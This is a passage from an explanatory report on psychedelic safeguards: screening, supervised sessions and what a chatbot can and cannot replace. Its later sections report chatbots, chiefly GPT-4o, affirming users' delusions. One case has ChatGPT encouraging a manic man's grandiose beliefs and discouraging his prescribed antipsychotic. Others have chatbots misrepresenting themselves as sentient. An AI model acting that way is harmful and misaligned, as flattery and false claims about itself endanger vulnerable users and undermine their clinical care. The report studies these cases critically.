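No trial described in these reviews has measured how much harm screening, preparation or a monitor prevents. The usual design can't measure this because every participant receives the same care. In the two main trials of MDMA for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), for example, both groups received the same therapy and only the contents of the capsule differed, so researchers could measure only the drug's effect with safeguards in place. They would need to vary the care and keep the drug the same to measure the effect of the safeguards.

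Gus Alva, an investigator in both COMP trials, told Kuntz that the improvements he saw depended on psychotherapy and trained supervision. He may be right, but the trials were not designed to test this.

The indirect evidence mostly supports the same conclusion. Doctors who gave patients LSD and mescaline decades ago, with less consistent screening and support, reported prolonged psychotic reactions in a small minority, whereas lasting psychosis has not emerged in modern trials. Hinkle, Choi and Yaden add that some of the early treatment involved extremely high and frequent doses, so better screening is not the only possible explanation for the difference. In a two-month study that Kéri describes, symptoms of psychosis and mania increased only among people who had taken a psychedelic in an illegal setting. This suggests that setting matters, but many participants dropped out, and people who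 use drugs illegally may differ in other ways from those who travel to a legal service.

No ethics committee would let researchers skip screening to see how many people became psychotic. But researchers could vary the amount of preparation or the number of follow-up calls, and Kéri calls for trials that test such components separately. McAlpine and colleagues' planned trial of an online preparation course is a step in that direction. Until there are results, trial safety figures apply only to the full package of care, so they can't show that a chatbot is safe when it supplies just one part, such as preparation or company during the trip.

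### When supervised care fails

Professional care also exposes patients to possible harm by the therapist, a danger that someone alone at home doesn't face. *Ethical issues with psychedelic-assisted treatments in psychiatry* (Caporuscio, Poppe and colleagues, 2025) reviews the academic debate and reports repeated warnings about sexual misconduct, abuse and exploitation. Patients are suggestible and may be unable to leave, and some therapists use touch to comfort them, which makes it harder to tell care from misconduct. Therapists can also pass on their own explanations of an illness, or their spiritual beliefs, to patients who are in no state to evaluate them. A chatbot could influence a user's beliefs in the same way.

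Proposed protections include clear rules on touch and having two therapists of different genders in the room. The second protection has failed at least once. In 2019 the Multidisciplinary Association for Psychedelic Studies (MAPS), a US non-profit that sponsored early MDMA research, disclosed ethical violations involving a participant and two therapists, a man and a woman, at a Canadian site of one of its trials. Nobody seems to have a reliable rate for such misconduct. Forms that cover headaches and blood pressure won't reveal it, and patients who depend on the therapist or remember the session only hazily may not report it.

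Misconduct was among the concerns when the FDA refused to approve MDMA-assisted therapy for PTSD in August 2024. *FDA Rejects MDMA-Assisted PTSD Therapy* (Storey, 2024) lists it alongside poor reporting of side effects, participants' earlier use of MDMA and the failure of blinding, since most people can tell whether they have taken the drug. BioSpace's *FDA Rejects Lykos’ MDMA-Assisted PTSD Therapy After Negative Adcomm* (2024) reported that the agency's outside advisers had already voted 10 to 1 against the treatment. The applicant, Lykos Therapeutics, grew out of MAPS.

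The safety figures in the two main MDMA trials were not alarming in themselves, but they might be incomplete. In the first trial, with 90 participants, all three serious suicidal events occurred in the placebo group. In the second, with 104, severe adverse events affected 9.4% of people on MDMA and 3.9% on placebo. Hinkle, Choi and Yaden say the FDA was concerned that the trials had systematically missed adverse events, especially effects relevant to whether people might misuse the drug. The agency asked for another trial and also questioned how long the benefits lasted, in a letter that Psychiatric Times (2025) reported it had made public in September 2025. Kéri stresses that refusing to approve a treatment shows only that the evidence fell short of the agency's standard, not that the treatment fails.

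Lykos, now called Resilient Pharmaceuticals, has since applied again without running a new late-stage trial, according to HCPLive (2026). In August, MAPS (2026) described the resubmission only as "reported".

### Where psilocybin stands in December 2026

The FDA has not approved psilocybin for any condition. Compass says that in its trials, depression scores improved by 3.6 and 3.8 points more with psilocybin than in the comparison groups, on a 60-point scale. It hopes to start selling the drug in the first half of 2027. When Compass completed its application on November 9, it expected an FDA voucher to shorten the review to one or two months. Three days later, Reuters reported that the FDA had shelved the voucher programme (Psychiatric Times, *What the FDA's Reported Voucher Pause Could Mean for Psilocybin Reviews*, 2026). The US health department says the programme is still running. As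 of late November, the FDA had not publicly confirmed accepting the application for review.

Without the voucher, Compass's timetable looks tight. Even a priority review, with its six-month goal, would last until at least May 2027, and a standard one until September or later. The Drug Enforcement Administration and individual states would then have to loosen their controls on the drug before anyone could sell it. The FDA also has no permanent head, and the White House withdrew its nominee on November 17.

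The rival developer, Usona, may be slightly ahead. Psychedelic Alpha's *Usona Files Psilocybin for Depression NDA as Race With Compass Tightens* (2026) reported on November 2 that Usona had completed its own application, for a broader group of people with depression, though neither Usona nor the FDA has confirmed this. Unnamed sources told Psychedelic Alpha that Usona and the FDA were already working out a risk management programme, which would set conditions on how clinics may use the drug.

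## Who should be screened out, and can a chatbot do it?

Clinics screen out people for whom a psychedelic would be too dangerous. The main reasons for exclusion are past or current psychosis, bipolar disorder, some heart conditions, certain medicines and a current risk of suicide. A chatbot can ask about all of these, but it can't check the answers or withhold the drug as a clinic can, and the user may have already taken it.

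### Who clinics turn away, and why

In *Human Hallucinogen Research* (2008), Johnson, Richards and Griffiths explain the safety rules for their studies at Johns Hopkins University. They consider psychotic disorders and bipolar disorder the most important conditions to exclude, because a psychedelic might set off a psychosis that lasts for days or months. Nobody knows whether the drug causes such an illness or only brings forward one that would have developed anyway. They also exclude people whose relatives have these disorders, since the risk is partly inherited. Even a second-degree relative of someone with schizophrenia, such as a niece or grandchild, is about six times as likely as other people to develop it.

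In 1960 Sidney Cohen asked researchers what had happened to the people they had given LSD or mescaline. Among 1,200 volunteers who weren't patients, the researchers reported one psychotic reaction that lasted more than 48 hours, in a volunteer whose identical twin had schizophrenia. Only 44 of the 62 researchers replied, so there may have been other cases.

The evidence for excluding everyone with schizophrenia is weaker than this near-universal practice suggests. Sabé, Sulstarova and colleagues (2024), in *Reconsidering evidence for psychedelic-induced psychosis*, put the rate of psychosis lasting more than 48 hours at 0.6% in randomized trials, 0.2% in uncontrolled trials, and 3.8% in uncontrolled trials that included people with schizophrenia. Most of the studies were of low quality. Some dated from the 1940s and 1950s, and doctors may have diagnosed schizophrenia too freely in the early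 research. Sabé and colleagues suggest that the diagnosis might not have to rule someone out of a trial, but recommend caution until there is better evidence. Their argument is about research with doctors at hand, so it offers little reassurance to someone with schizophrenia who plans to take mushrooms at home.

Heart disease matters because psychedelics moderately raise pulse and blood pressure. Johnson and colleagues took four blood pressure readings on at least two days, along with a heart tracing and blood and urine tests. None of their first 54 participants had a rise they considered medically dangerous. Separately, long-term use of drugs that activate one type of serotonin receptor can stiffen the heart valves. The US FDA's 2023 draft guidance on psychedelic trials, *Psychedelic Drugs*, therefore recommended excluding people with valve disease or high pressure in the arteries of the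 lungs from trials that give such drugs repeatedly. The final version of July 2026 still excludes people with valve disease from trials of these drugs, according to a summary by the law firm Baker Donelson, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Psychedelic Drugs for Clinical Investigations*.

Some medicines change the effects of psychedelics and MDMA. Lithium, a common treatment for bipolar disorder, and older antidepressants called tricyclics can strengthen a psychedelic's effects, and people have reported seizures after combining lithium with a psychedelic. SSRIs, the most common modern antidepressants, may also strengthen the effects when someone has just started them but tend to weaken them after long use. Monoamine oxidase inhibitors, another group of antidepressants, can cause a life-threatening surge in blood pressure when combined with MDMA. Johnson and colleagues also advise asking about supplements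 such as St John's wort, which a participant might not think of as medicine.

People do mix these drugs outside clinics. *Content analysis of Reddit posts about coadministration of selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors* examined 443 posts about taking psilocybin mushrooms with an SSRI. Eight per cent described bad physical or psychological effects, including 13 possible cases of serotonin toxicity, a dangerous excess of serotonin activity. The trip was weaker in 54% of the posts and unchanged in strength in 39%. Because people choose what to post, these figures aren't rates of harm, but they suggest that nobody can predict how the combination will affect a particular user.

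Suicidal thinking raises a different problem, because a trial could delay urgent treatment. For this reason, Johnson and colleagues exclude people from trials for depression or anxiety if their symptoms are severe enough to need medication immediately. The University College London trial by McAlpine and colleagues is stricter, partly because it recruits only healthy volunteers.

| Reason for exclusion | Johnson and colleagues | McAlpine and colleagues |
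|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or bipolar disorder | Any history, except psychosis caused by a drug or medical condition | Any history |
| Family history of either | First- or second-degree relatives | Immediate family |
| Depression | Current or recent, for example within five years (healthy volunteers) | Any history, with possible exceptions after five years of stable remission |
| Suicide risk | Symptoms that need immediate medication (treatment trials) | Past serious suicidal thinking or any past attempt |
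| Resting blood pressure | Above 140/90 | Above 130/80, at the clinicians' discretion |
| Pregnancy | Yes | Yes, also when planned or while breastfeeding |

The FDA has not turned such lists into a standard. Its final guidance says it "does not address inclusion and exclusion criteria", as Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *Psychedelics*. But it warns companies against unnecessarily excluding people because of age, pregnancy or other treatments if they are meant to receive the drug after approval. Excluding people from a trial protects them, but it also keeps researchers from learning how the drug affects them.

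Oregon has a much shorter list for its legal psilocybin services. Under the rules in force when the first centres opened in 2023, clients had to be at least 21. The state barred anyone who had taken lithium in the previous 30 days, had ever been diagnosed with or treated for active psychosis, or was currently thinking of harming themselves or someone else. Clients answered screening questions on a form and didn't need a doctor's referral. Oregon's system is the closest of those described here to what a chatbot could do, but a licensed facilitator still met the client before the session.

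### The interview and the preparation

In research, a questionnaire is only the first step in screening. Applicants to McAlpine and colleagues' trial who pass an online questionnaire have a video or phone call with a researcher, who conducts a standard psychiatric interview and asks about personality and past trauma. A clinical psychologist then interviews them again online, and staff measure their blood pressure in person. Applicants must also give an emergency contact, name someone to accompany them home and let the team contact their doctor.

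Checks continue until the drug is taken. On the morning of the session at Johns Hopkins, a staff member asked each volunteer about sleep, recent stress and whether they had followed the rules on food and medicines. The session could be postponed if the volunteer had slept badly or just received terrible news. These conversations also built trust, which Johnson and colleagues regard as a safeguard in itself because a frightened participant may try to leave the building.

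McAlpine and colleagues are testing how much of the preparation for a drug session can be done by software. Their 21-day online course covers the usual steps, and each day volunteers also keep a journal, record their mood and do a practice of 20 to 50 minutes. Half of the planned 40 volunteers meditate to music, and the rest only listen to the music. In-person preparation is reduced to two meetings totalling 60 to 75 minutes, but two guides stay with each volunteer throughout the drug session.

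The trial can't show that software prepares people as well as a therapist does, because it has no group prepared in the usual way. It mainly tests whether volunteers complete the course and stay in the study. Follow-up runs until September 2027. The trial also doesn't test automated screening, because people decide who may take part.

### What a chatbot can find out

A chatbot can ask every question on Oregon's form in a minute and explain why each one matters. Some users may answer it more frankly than they would a doctor, because they are less afraid of the consequences.

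Users can answer screening questions honestly and still be wrong. A 20-year-old in the early stages of schizophrenia may have no diagnosis to report, and many people don't know why a grandparent spent months in hospital. Users who have already decided to take the drug also have a reason to lie, especially if they know which answer ends the conversation. A trial team can call the applicant's doctor, but a chatbot usually has only the user's answers. Telling a user that lithium rules them out could also cause harm, because they might stop taking it to qualify, and stopping suddenly can bring on mania.

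A model can also infer things the user hasn't said. *Practitioner Perspectives on the Uses of Generative AI Chatbots in Mental Health* (Goldie, Dennis and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which ChatGPT screened women's accounts of giving birth for post-traumatic stress disorder. It caught 85% of the women who had the disorder (a sensitivity of 85%) and wrongly flagged 25% of those who didn't (a specificity of 75%). A few confused lines typed on LSD contain far less to work with than a birth story, which is a fairly complete account of one event. Another study the paper cites found ChatGPT's mental health assessments acceptable in simple cases but inappropriate and potentially harmful in complex ones. One of the 23 practitioners interviewed for the paper would accept a chatbot as an emergency point of contact, but not for anything involving complex risk.

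Memory of earlier chats sometimes helps. If a user asked about lithium side effects in March and about mushrooms in June, the chatbot has good reason to ask whether they take lithium. It shouldn't assume they do, because the March question might have been about a sister's prescription.

Companies can also estimate age. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it was building a system to predict whether users were under 18 from how they used ChatGPT, and that it would treat doubtful cases as minors. This could keep some drug conversations away from children, but it would do little about psychosis. The warning signs of schizophrenia typically appear between the late teens and the mid-twenties, and the system would treat most people in that age range as adults. It would also let through 18- to 20-year-olds, who are too young for Oregon's services and for McAlpine and colleagues' trial.

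If the user has already taken the drug, it is too late to screen them out. The same questions are still worth asking, because a history of mania or a dose of lithium that morning is a reason to get help sooner. But the answers may be less reliable, since the drug may have affected the user's memory and judgement.

### Do people at risk of psychosis use chatbots more?

The people a clinic would examine most carefully seem to be unusually heavy users of chatbots. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) analysed a July 2025 survey of 952 Americans aged 18 to 25. The participants completed a 21-item questionnaire about unusual experiences and how distressing they were, and 28 per cent scored above the cut-off for elevated risk. A score above the cut-off is not a diagnosis, and most of the participants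 who scored above it will probably never develop a psychotic disorder. The questionnaire is normally used to identify people for a clinician to interview.

The two groups were about equally likely to have tried a chatbot, but among the 846 who had, their habits and beliefs differed.

| Answer | Low risk (605 people) | Elevated risk (241 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Uses chatbots several times a day | 9.9% | 22.0% |
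| Sees AI as a therapist | 22.0% | 46.5% |
| AI can reveal that I am special, unique or powerful | 8.8% | 28.2% |
| AI gives me facts about how others are working to harm me | 3.1% | 17.0% |
| AI is at its core an attempt by powerful people to control the world | 14.7% | 30.7% |

Typical session length did not clearly differ. The survey was done only once, so it can't show whether chatbots contribute to unusual beliefs or people who already have such beliefs use chatbots more. Buck and Maheux also acknowledge that their measures may overlap, since both the risk questionnaire and the AI questions ask about odd ideas. People who take paid online surveys may also use more technology than other young adults.

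The last row shows why inferring risk from what someone says is so difficult. People at elevated risk were twice as likely to agree that powerful people use AI to control the world. But the low-risk group was much larger, so a program that flagged everyone who agreed would have flagged more low-risk people (89) than people at elevated risk (74).

### Why most alarms would be false

The same problem gets much worse when danger is rare. Suppose 1,500 of a chatbot's 1,000,000 users are in danger this week. That share, 0.15%, is the same as OpenAI's estimate for explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose also that the company's detector has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, figures assumed for this example.

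The detector catches 90% of the 1,500 people in danger, which is 1,350, and misses 150. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 998,500, which is 9,985. The share of flags that are right is therefore

1,350 ÷ (1,350 + 9,985) = 11.9%.

So a detector that correctly clears 99% of safe users (99% specificity) is still wrong about seven of every eight people it flags. The table shows that the share of wrong flags depends mostly on specificity. The last row uses the accuracy from the childbirth study, but a crisis detector might do better or worse.

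| Sensitivity | Specificity | People in danger flagged | Others flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.9% | 1,350 | about 1,000 | 57% |
| 90% | 99% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| 85% | 75% | 1,275 | 249,625 | 0.5% |

Whether 12% is good enough depends on how the company responds. With about 7.4 false alarms for every correct one, a response is worthwhile only if it helps a person in danger more than 7.4 times as much as it harms a person who is fine. A gentle response, such as asking directly whether the user is safe or showing a crisis line's number, probably meets that standard, because the seven or so people who didn't need it lose a few seconds and may be annoyed.

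Drastic responses, such as locking the account or sending the police, are much harder to justify on the flag alone. A mistaken police visit can frighten or endanger someone, and could be especially damaging to a person who already feels watched. In Buck and Maheux's survey, 13.7% of the elevated-risk group agreed that AI was secretly monitoring them specifically, and an unexplained visit triggered by a hidden score would seem to confirm that belief.

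False alarms also accumulate. If the detector wrongly flagged a random 1% of users who were not in danger each week, about 41% of them would be flagged at least once in a year. In practice, the errors would probably fall repeatedly on the same people, such as novelists who write about suicide or nurses who ask about overdoses. Staff could reduce the mistakes by reading every flagged conversation, but with 800 million weekly users, this detector would produce about 9 million flags a week.

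A cheaper second step is to ask a follow-up question. Suppose that 80% of the flagged people who are in danger confirm it when asked, and that the chatbot mistakes the answers of 10% of the others for a yes. That leaves 1,080 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones, so just over half are right. But the system now misses 420 of the 1,500 people in danger instead of 150, and it could miss more because suicidal people often deny any intent. A "yes" is therefore a good reason to do more, including bringing in another person, but the chatbot shouldn't drop the matter just because someone says no.

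### Does screening drive away people who have nowhere else to go?

Screening people out might leave them worse off. Someone who tells a chatbot about their bipolar disorder and gets a refusal can open another chatbot and leave the diagnosis out. They will then get worse advice than if nobody had asked. A refusal may also leave someone who is already on the drug with nobody to turn to. Clinical trials have a similar problem, since a rejected volunteer can still buy mushrooms, but trial staff can explain the decision and suggest other treatment.

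This is a strong argument against ending the conversation when someone gives a worrying answer, but a much weaker one against asking screening questions. A chatbot can decline to help a person with a history of psychosis plan a trip but still explain the danger and keep talking about whatever made them want to take the drug. Users also have less reason to lie if an honest answer doesn't end the conversation. Some will still leave when they hear advice they dislike, which is a real loss for a person with nobody else to talk to.

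No study described here has measured how many people leave or lie when a chatbot asks such questions. A company could find out fairly easily by randomly varying the wording and whether the chatbot gives a reason for asking, then comparing how many users answer and how many stay. It would be harder to learn whether those who left came to harm, because the company would have lost contact with them.

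## What can a chatbot do for, or to, someone during an altered state?

A chatbot can give a frightened person some of the reassurance a trained monitor would, and this may help. It can't do most of the rest of a monitor's job, which is physical and often silent. It can also explain the experience to someone unusually ready to believe the explanation, which monitors try to avoid doing. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man who became manic after taking several drugs and discussed his "spiritual awakening" with ChatGPT until he was in hospital.

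### What a supervised session requires

The FDA's final guidance of July 2026 recommends that two monitors watch each participant in a psychedelic trial. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), the lead monitor should have graduate-level professional training and an independent licence in psychotherapy, and the assistant monitor should have at least a year of clinical experience in a licensed mental health setting. If the lead monitor isn't a physician, a physician should be on call and able to reach the site within 15 minutes, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *FDA issues psychedelic drug clinical trial guidance*. The FDA dropped the draft's list of example professions after commenters asked it to let more kinds of people serve, according to the regulatory news service RAPS.

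At Johns Hopkins, two monitors attend each session so that the participant is never alone, even when one monitor goes to the toilet. By the day of the session, the participant has spent at least eight hours with the lead monitor over four or more meetings. Participants also hand over their mobile phones, which they would need to use a chatbot, and the room has no telephone. In an earlier study elsewhere, a participant used the phone in the session room to call a companion, and the two fled the site.

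A chatbot can ask someone in an altered state to stay indoors but can't stop them from leaving. Staff who supervise people in person take that risk seriously. In the early 1960s, Walter Pahnke gave seminary students psilocybin or a placebo in a basement chapel while a Good Friday service played over speakers. One student on psilocybin walked out, convinced that God had chosen him to announce an age of peace. The staff caught up with him and gave him an antipsychotic when they couldn't calm him down.

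Monitors also check the body on a schedule. In *Safety, feasibility, tolerability, and clinical effects of repeated psilocybin dosing*, the plan for a trial in obsessive-compulsive disorder, a facilitator measures blood pressure, heart rate and temperature and asks the participant to rate their distress from 0 to 100. The facilitator does this before the dose, 15 and 30 minutes after it, every half hour until the two-hour mark, and then hourly until the session ends. A chatbot could ask for the distress rating, and a user with a smartwatch could report a heart rate. But a trial also has someone who can act on a bad reading and keeps medicine for dangerously high blood pressure nearby.

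In McAlpine and colleagues' trial, volunteers spend about eight hours at the research site. Staff check them for remaining drug effects and dissociation, and let them go home with their companion only when satisfied that the drug has worn off. A conversation with a chatbot ends whenever the user stops typing, even if the drug is still affecting them.

### Silence, reassurance and touch

For much of a psychedelic therapy session, nobody speaks while the participant lies down with an eye mask and headphones and listens to a playlist chosen in advance. *Music Playlist Use in Clinical Trials of Psychedelic Assisted Psychotherapy*, a systematic review, found that 25 studies reported using playlists, and in 20 the staff encouraged participants to wear eyeshades or close their eyes. If a participant starts to chat, the monitors may encourage them to turn their attention back to their inner experience,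 according to *Psychedelics and Psychotherapy*. Johns Hopkins staff ask participants to "collect experiences" to discuss later and discourage them from analysing anything while the drug is still working. Occasionally a monitor asks the participant to describe where they find themselves, mainly to check that they aren't in distress.

A chatbot answers every message and does nothing until someone writes or speaks to it, so it can't keep them company in silence. To use one, a person has to put the experience into words, and unless they speak aloud, they also have to take off any eye mask and look at a screen.

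When participants are frightened, monitors reassure them without telling them what their visions mean. They remind the person that they are in a study, that they have taken a drug and that they will be back to normal in a certain number of hours. Caporuscio and colleagues' caution about therapists' beliefs applies to materialist explanations as well as spiritual ones. Monitors should also avoid arguing, because insisting on what is real can make a bad reaction worse. They encourage the participant to surrender to the experience and trust that it will pass. At Johns Hopkins, reassurance was enough to deal with every case of acute distress among the first 54 volunteers who took a high dose of psilocybin.

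Advice to surrender to the experience is good for a screened volunteer on a couch with two people nearby. It could be terrible for someone standing on a balcony, or for someone who has slept five hours in the past week and whose drug wore off days ago. A chatbot can easily give the same advice as a monitor, but it may not know which of these people it is talking to.

Many participants in *Participant Experiences of Therapeutic Touch in Psilocybin‐Assisted Therapy* found touch less distracting than verbal support. One woman said it reassured her that the ordinary world was still there without pulling her out of the experience. But touch can also interrupt, and another participant was grateful to have been left alone while upset.

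McHerron, Barber and colleagues (2025), in *The ethical use of therapeutic touch in psychedelic-assisted therapy*, interviewed 16 researchers in Australia, New Zealand and the United States about how they get participants' consent to touch. This touch might include steadying someone on the way to the bathroom, holding a hand, or giving the person something to push against. The interviewees said participants should decide before the session what touch they will accept. A person on a psychedelic is more suggestible and less able to weigh decisions, so the interviewees also wanted limits on adding new kinds of touch once the drug has taken effect.

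This rule can be hard to follow. Someone who refused all touch while sober may reach for a hand during a terrifying vision. McHerron and colleagues note that MAPS warned in its guidelines for MDMA therapy that withholding comfort at such a moment could feel like "abuse by neglect". But a therapist who takes the hand overrides a boundary the person set while sober, and the person may resent it later. McHerron and colleagues wanted clearer guidance for these cases.

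Oregon has written the principle into law. As of early 2025, the client consent form in *Or. Admin. Code § 333-333-5040* barred facilitators from touching clients without written consent given before the session. Clients in a group could also agree beforehand to supportive touch from one another, but *Or. Admin. Code § 333-333-5120* limited this to hugs and hands placed on the hands, feet or shoulders.

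A chatbot can't touch anyone, but the same problem arises when a user changes their instructions during a trip. Someone might set up a cautious assistant while sober and then, three hours after taking LSD, ask it to stop giving warnings and speak as a spirit guide. The chatbot would normally treat the newer request as the user's real wish, but a monitor would give more weight to the older one.

### How a chatbot might strengthen a delusion

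"AI psychosis" is a popular name, not a diagnosis, for delusions that appear or get worse during heavy chatbot use. Olisaeloka and colleagues, among others, think it develops through a loop. In someone on a psychedelic, the loop would work like this. The drug makes the person more suggestible and makes a passing thought feel like a revelation. They type the thought to a chatbot, which agrees and adds details. The person becomes more certain and returns with a bigger version of the idea. Friends who express doubts seem less understanding than the chatbot, so the person talks less to the people most likely to notice that something is wrong.

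The evidence for the first step comes mainly from studies of LSD. *Modulation of Social Cognition via Hallucinogens and “Entactogens”* describes two experiments. In the first, researchers gave LSD to 10 healthy volunteers and suggested experiences to them. According to *Right-Wing Psychedelia*, these included feeling an arm grow heavier and drinking especially refreshing water. LSD made the suggested experiences more intense. However, the sample was tiny, and imagining a heavy arm is very different from adopting a belief.

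The second experiment is closer to what a chatbot does. People on LSD moved their opinions further towards those of a group, but only when the group's opinions were already fairly close to their own. A sycophantic chatbot usually stays close to the user's opinion, because it repeats their idea in a slightly grander form. If the finding also applies to chatbots, an agreeable one could influence a person on LSD more than one that flatly contradicted them. Nobody seems to have tried the experiment with a chatbot in place of the group.

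Suggestibility also seems to be part of how the treatment works. In a trial described in *Predictors of the Effectiveness of Psychedelics in Treating Depression*, people who were more suggestible before treatment improved more on psilocybin, but not on escitalopram, an ordinary antidepressant. *The Psychedelic Future of Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Treatment* warns that the same openness could produce false memories or beliefs, so a lot depends on who makes the suggestions. *Psychedelics as Tools for Belief Transmission* follows a man called Adrien through psychedelic rituals at Takiwasi, a centre in Peru. His experiences, and his understanding of them, gradually came to reflect what people he saw as authorities had told him. McHerron and colleagues add that suggestibility may outlast the drug, which would make a conversation the next day risky too.

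The sense of revelation is well documented and doesn't require a spiritual setting. In *Psychedelics align brain activity with context*, people took psilocybin for the first time and had their brains scanned. Half of them later ranked the experience among the most meaningful of their lives, and one described melding with the scanner.

Shah and Morrin cite two experiments on sycophantic AI. Rathje and colleagues (2025) found that it made people's attitudes more extreme and made them overconfident. Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that it made people less inclined to help others and encouraged them to depend on the chatbot. The first result supports the step in which conviction grows, though holding an opinion more firmly is very different from believing that you have created a universe. The second offers some support for the step in which people withdraw from others, but feeling less considerate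 is much milder than cutting off a family. Neither experiment was about delusions or drugs.

Chat logs show the elaboration step most directly. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) summarizes a study by Moore and colleagues of 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations (about 82 messages each), mostly with GPT-4o, an older model behind ChatGPT. The chatbots kept affirming distorted beliefs, misrepresented themselves as sentient and responded inconsistently to talk of suicide or violence. One participant died by suicide. The participants were people whose chatbot use had gone badly, so the logs show what a delusional spiral looks like but not how many users enter one.

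The evidence for the last step, withdrawal, comes mostly from individual cases. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Tong, Gong and Yao, 2026) cites research suggesting that isolation helps keep delusions going because the person hears fewer ordinary explanations. Abesadze and colleagues' review describes a 19-year-old with a first episode of psychosis who talked for hours a day to a chatbot he called Noah. He said it was the only person who understood him. It agreed with his fear that medicines were poison, and he didn't take his antipsychotic tablets as prescribed, so the drug appeared not to work. He improved after his doctors switched him to a long-acting injection and helped him reconnect with people.

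The number of such cases is uncertain. Olisaeloka and colleagues cite a Danish review of psychiatric notes that found 38 patients whose chatbot use appeared to have harmed them, most often through delusions, suicidality or self-harm. The review could include only what clinicians happened to ask about and write down. Abesadze and colleagues refer to 35 reported instances, but that figure counts publications rather than patients, and the publications include opinion articles, a survey of Chinese students and a review of 36 cases reported in the media.

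The loop could also start with the illness, since someone becoming psychotic may sleep less, withdraw from friends and talk to a chatbot all night because of the psychosis. Tong and colleagues use the term "AI-induced psychosis" but say they don't mean it causally. They think the reported cases are probably a mix that includes psychotic illnesses that merely take AI as their subject and odd beliefs that never amount to psychosis. *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, a commentary, argues that the condition is familiar but that a machine can now go along with it more easily. That seems the safest reading of the evidence so far. People have long had delusions about radios and satellites, but a chatbot, unlike those devices, can answer questions about the delusion.

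### A man who used ChatGPT for "post-psychedelic integration"

Shah and Morrin had both the patient's medical record and a transcript of his conversation with the chatbot, which most reports lack. The patient was in his thirties and had no psychiatric history and no known family history of mental illness. He used ketamine and psilocybin a few times a year and was under strain from work, gambling debts and the death of a parent a few years earlier.

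He took a large amount of psilocybin, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, at a recreational event. Over the following week he was euphoric, his thoughts raced and he approached strangers. He slept about five hours in six nights. He came to believe that his brain had been rewired and perfected, and that scientists should study it because it was linked to AI. His partner and a friend were worried and went with him to a London emergency department. By then he was neither intoxicated nor in withdrawal, and had no hallucinations. He told the staff that he had been using ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for "post-psychedelic integration".

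He started the conversation after taking the drugs, asking how magic mushrooms could "unleash" his potential. ChatGPT emphasized the benefits, mentioned the risks briefly and advised him on how often to take mushrooms and how to handle anxiety afterwards. His messages then became grander. He planned to leave his job for a music career, thought he had "cracked the code" and expected his recorded thoughts to make him rich and famous. He worried about his safety if the message spread around the world, and asked whether he had created a parallel universe.

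Some of ChatGPT's replies were sensible. It told him to sleep, not to quit his job without a plan and not to release an unedited two-hour recording of his thoughts. It said he had created a parallel universe only in the sense that his perception had changed. But most of the conversation encouraged him. When he asked whether he had completed life, it told him, "you've completed Level 1 of Enlightenment". It also offered ideas for branding and promoting his revelations, whereas Pahnke's staff had chased after a student who wanted to announce a new age.

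He also asked ChatGPT what mania was, which was the right question. It explained that people with mania usually lose insight, then treated his asking as a sign of strength, which made the question sound like evidence that he wasn't manic. But insight can be partial, and a person can wonder about mania while still believing they have a perfected brain. When he asked whether its answers were correct, ChatGPT assured him that they were and claimed to draw on neuroscience, first-hand accounts of psychedelics and its deep care for him.

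The chatbot continued in the same way once he was in hospital. It suggested that other people could mistake his awakening for a mental health crisis and that "systems react instead of understand". It recommended supplements and discouraged him from taking olanzapine, an antipsychotic that the emergency doctors had prescribed. He refused the drug and said that the chatbot's advice had influenced him.

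The doctors judged that he needed to be in hospital because his disinhibited behaviour could accidentally harm him or others. He understood too little of his condition to consent, so they detained him under Section 2 of the Mental Health Act, which allows up to 28 days of compulsory assessment and treatment in England and Wales. On the ward he agreed to take olanzapine. He also had sleeping tablets, occupational and music therapy, and three sessions with a psychologist. His family had already limited his laptop use, and the staff added "no ChatGPT" to his care plan. Shah and Morrin acknowledge that this restricted his legal right to receive information. They considered it justified because he couldn't make a sound decision about chatbot use at the time, and the ban was temporary and regularly reviewed.

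His sleep returned to normal over two weeks, his speech slowed and his grand ideas faded. After the hospital ended his detention, he stayed for a while as a voluntary patient, then went home. He now called the episode a "drug, music, AI, spiritual psychosis", and he agreed to keep the chatbot restriction.

He then spent six weeks in a private hospital, where staff at first found him hypomanic and lacking insight. He refused olanzapine again, this time with the capacity to decide, and his doctors stopped it. He continued with group therapy and recovered without the psychosis returning. After leaving hospital, he stayed off psychedelics and used chatbots less.

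He later wrote that he trusted AI because he had used it reliably at home and at work for years. He described the conversation as "never-ending because the computer can always reply", and said he had begun to ignore his family, friends and doctors. His account closely matches the proposed loop, including the withdrawal, though he wrote it after clinicians had taught him about the limits of AI advice.

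### How much of this did ChatGPT cause?

Shah and Morrin think the drugs are the more likely cause and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative. Drug use, lack of sleep and stress can each bring on mania or psychosis without a chatbot. They diagnosed a drug-induced manic episode with psychotic features, but only long-term follow-up could rule out bipolar disorder. They also couldn't see his other chats, in which he may have asked ChatGPT to be supportive.

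His recovery doesn't settle the question either, because the chatbot ban began around the same time as the medication, regular sleep and abstinence from drugs. Any of these could have helped, or he could have recovered with time.

The patient's refusal of olanzapine is the strongest evidence that ChatGPT changed what happened, because he gave its advice as a reason. But he refused the same drug weeks later, after his care team had restricted his chatbot use, so he may simply not have wanted it. Advice to refuse an antipsychotic is still dangerous even if it doesn't change the patient's decision, and a human trip sitter who gave it to a man in an emergency department would deserve serious blame.

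After recovering, he gave the same prompt to another company's model or another version, and it suggested that he see a health professional. This is encouraging but proves little, because a single prompt is an easier test than a week of conversation in which the model has already agreed with nearly everything. Shah and Morrin also point out that replies vary between models, versions and even sessions, so we can't tell from this case how a current chatbot would behave.

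### When can a chatbot help?

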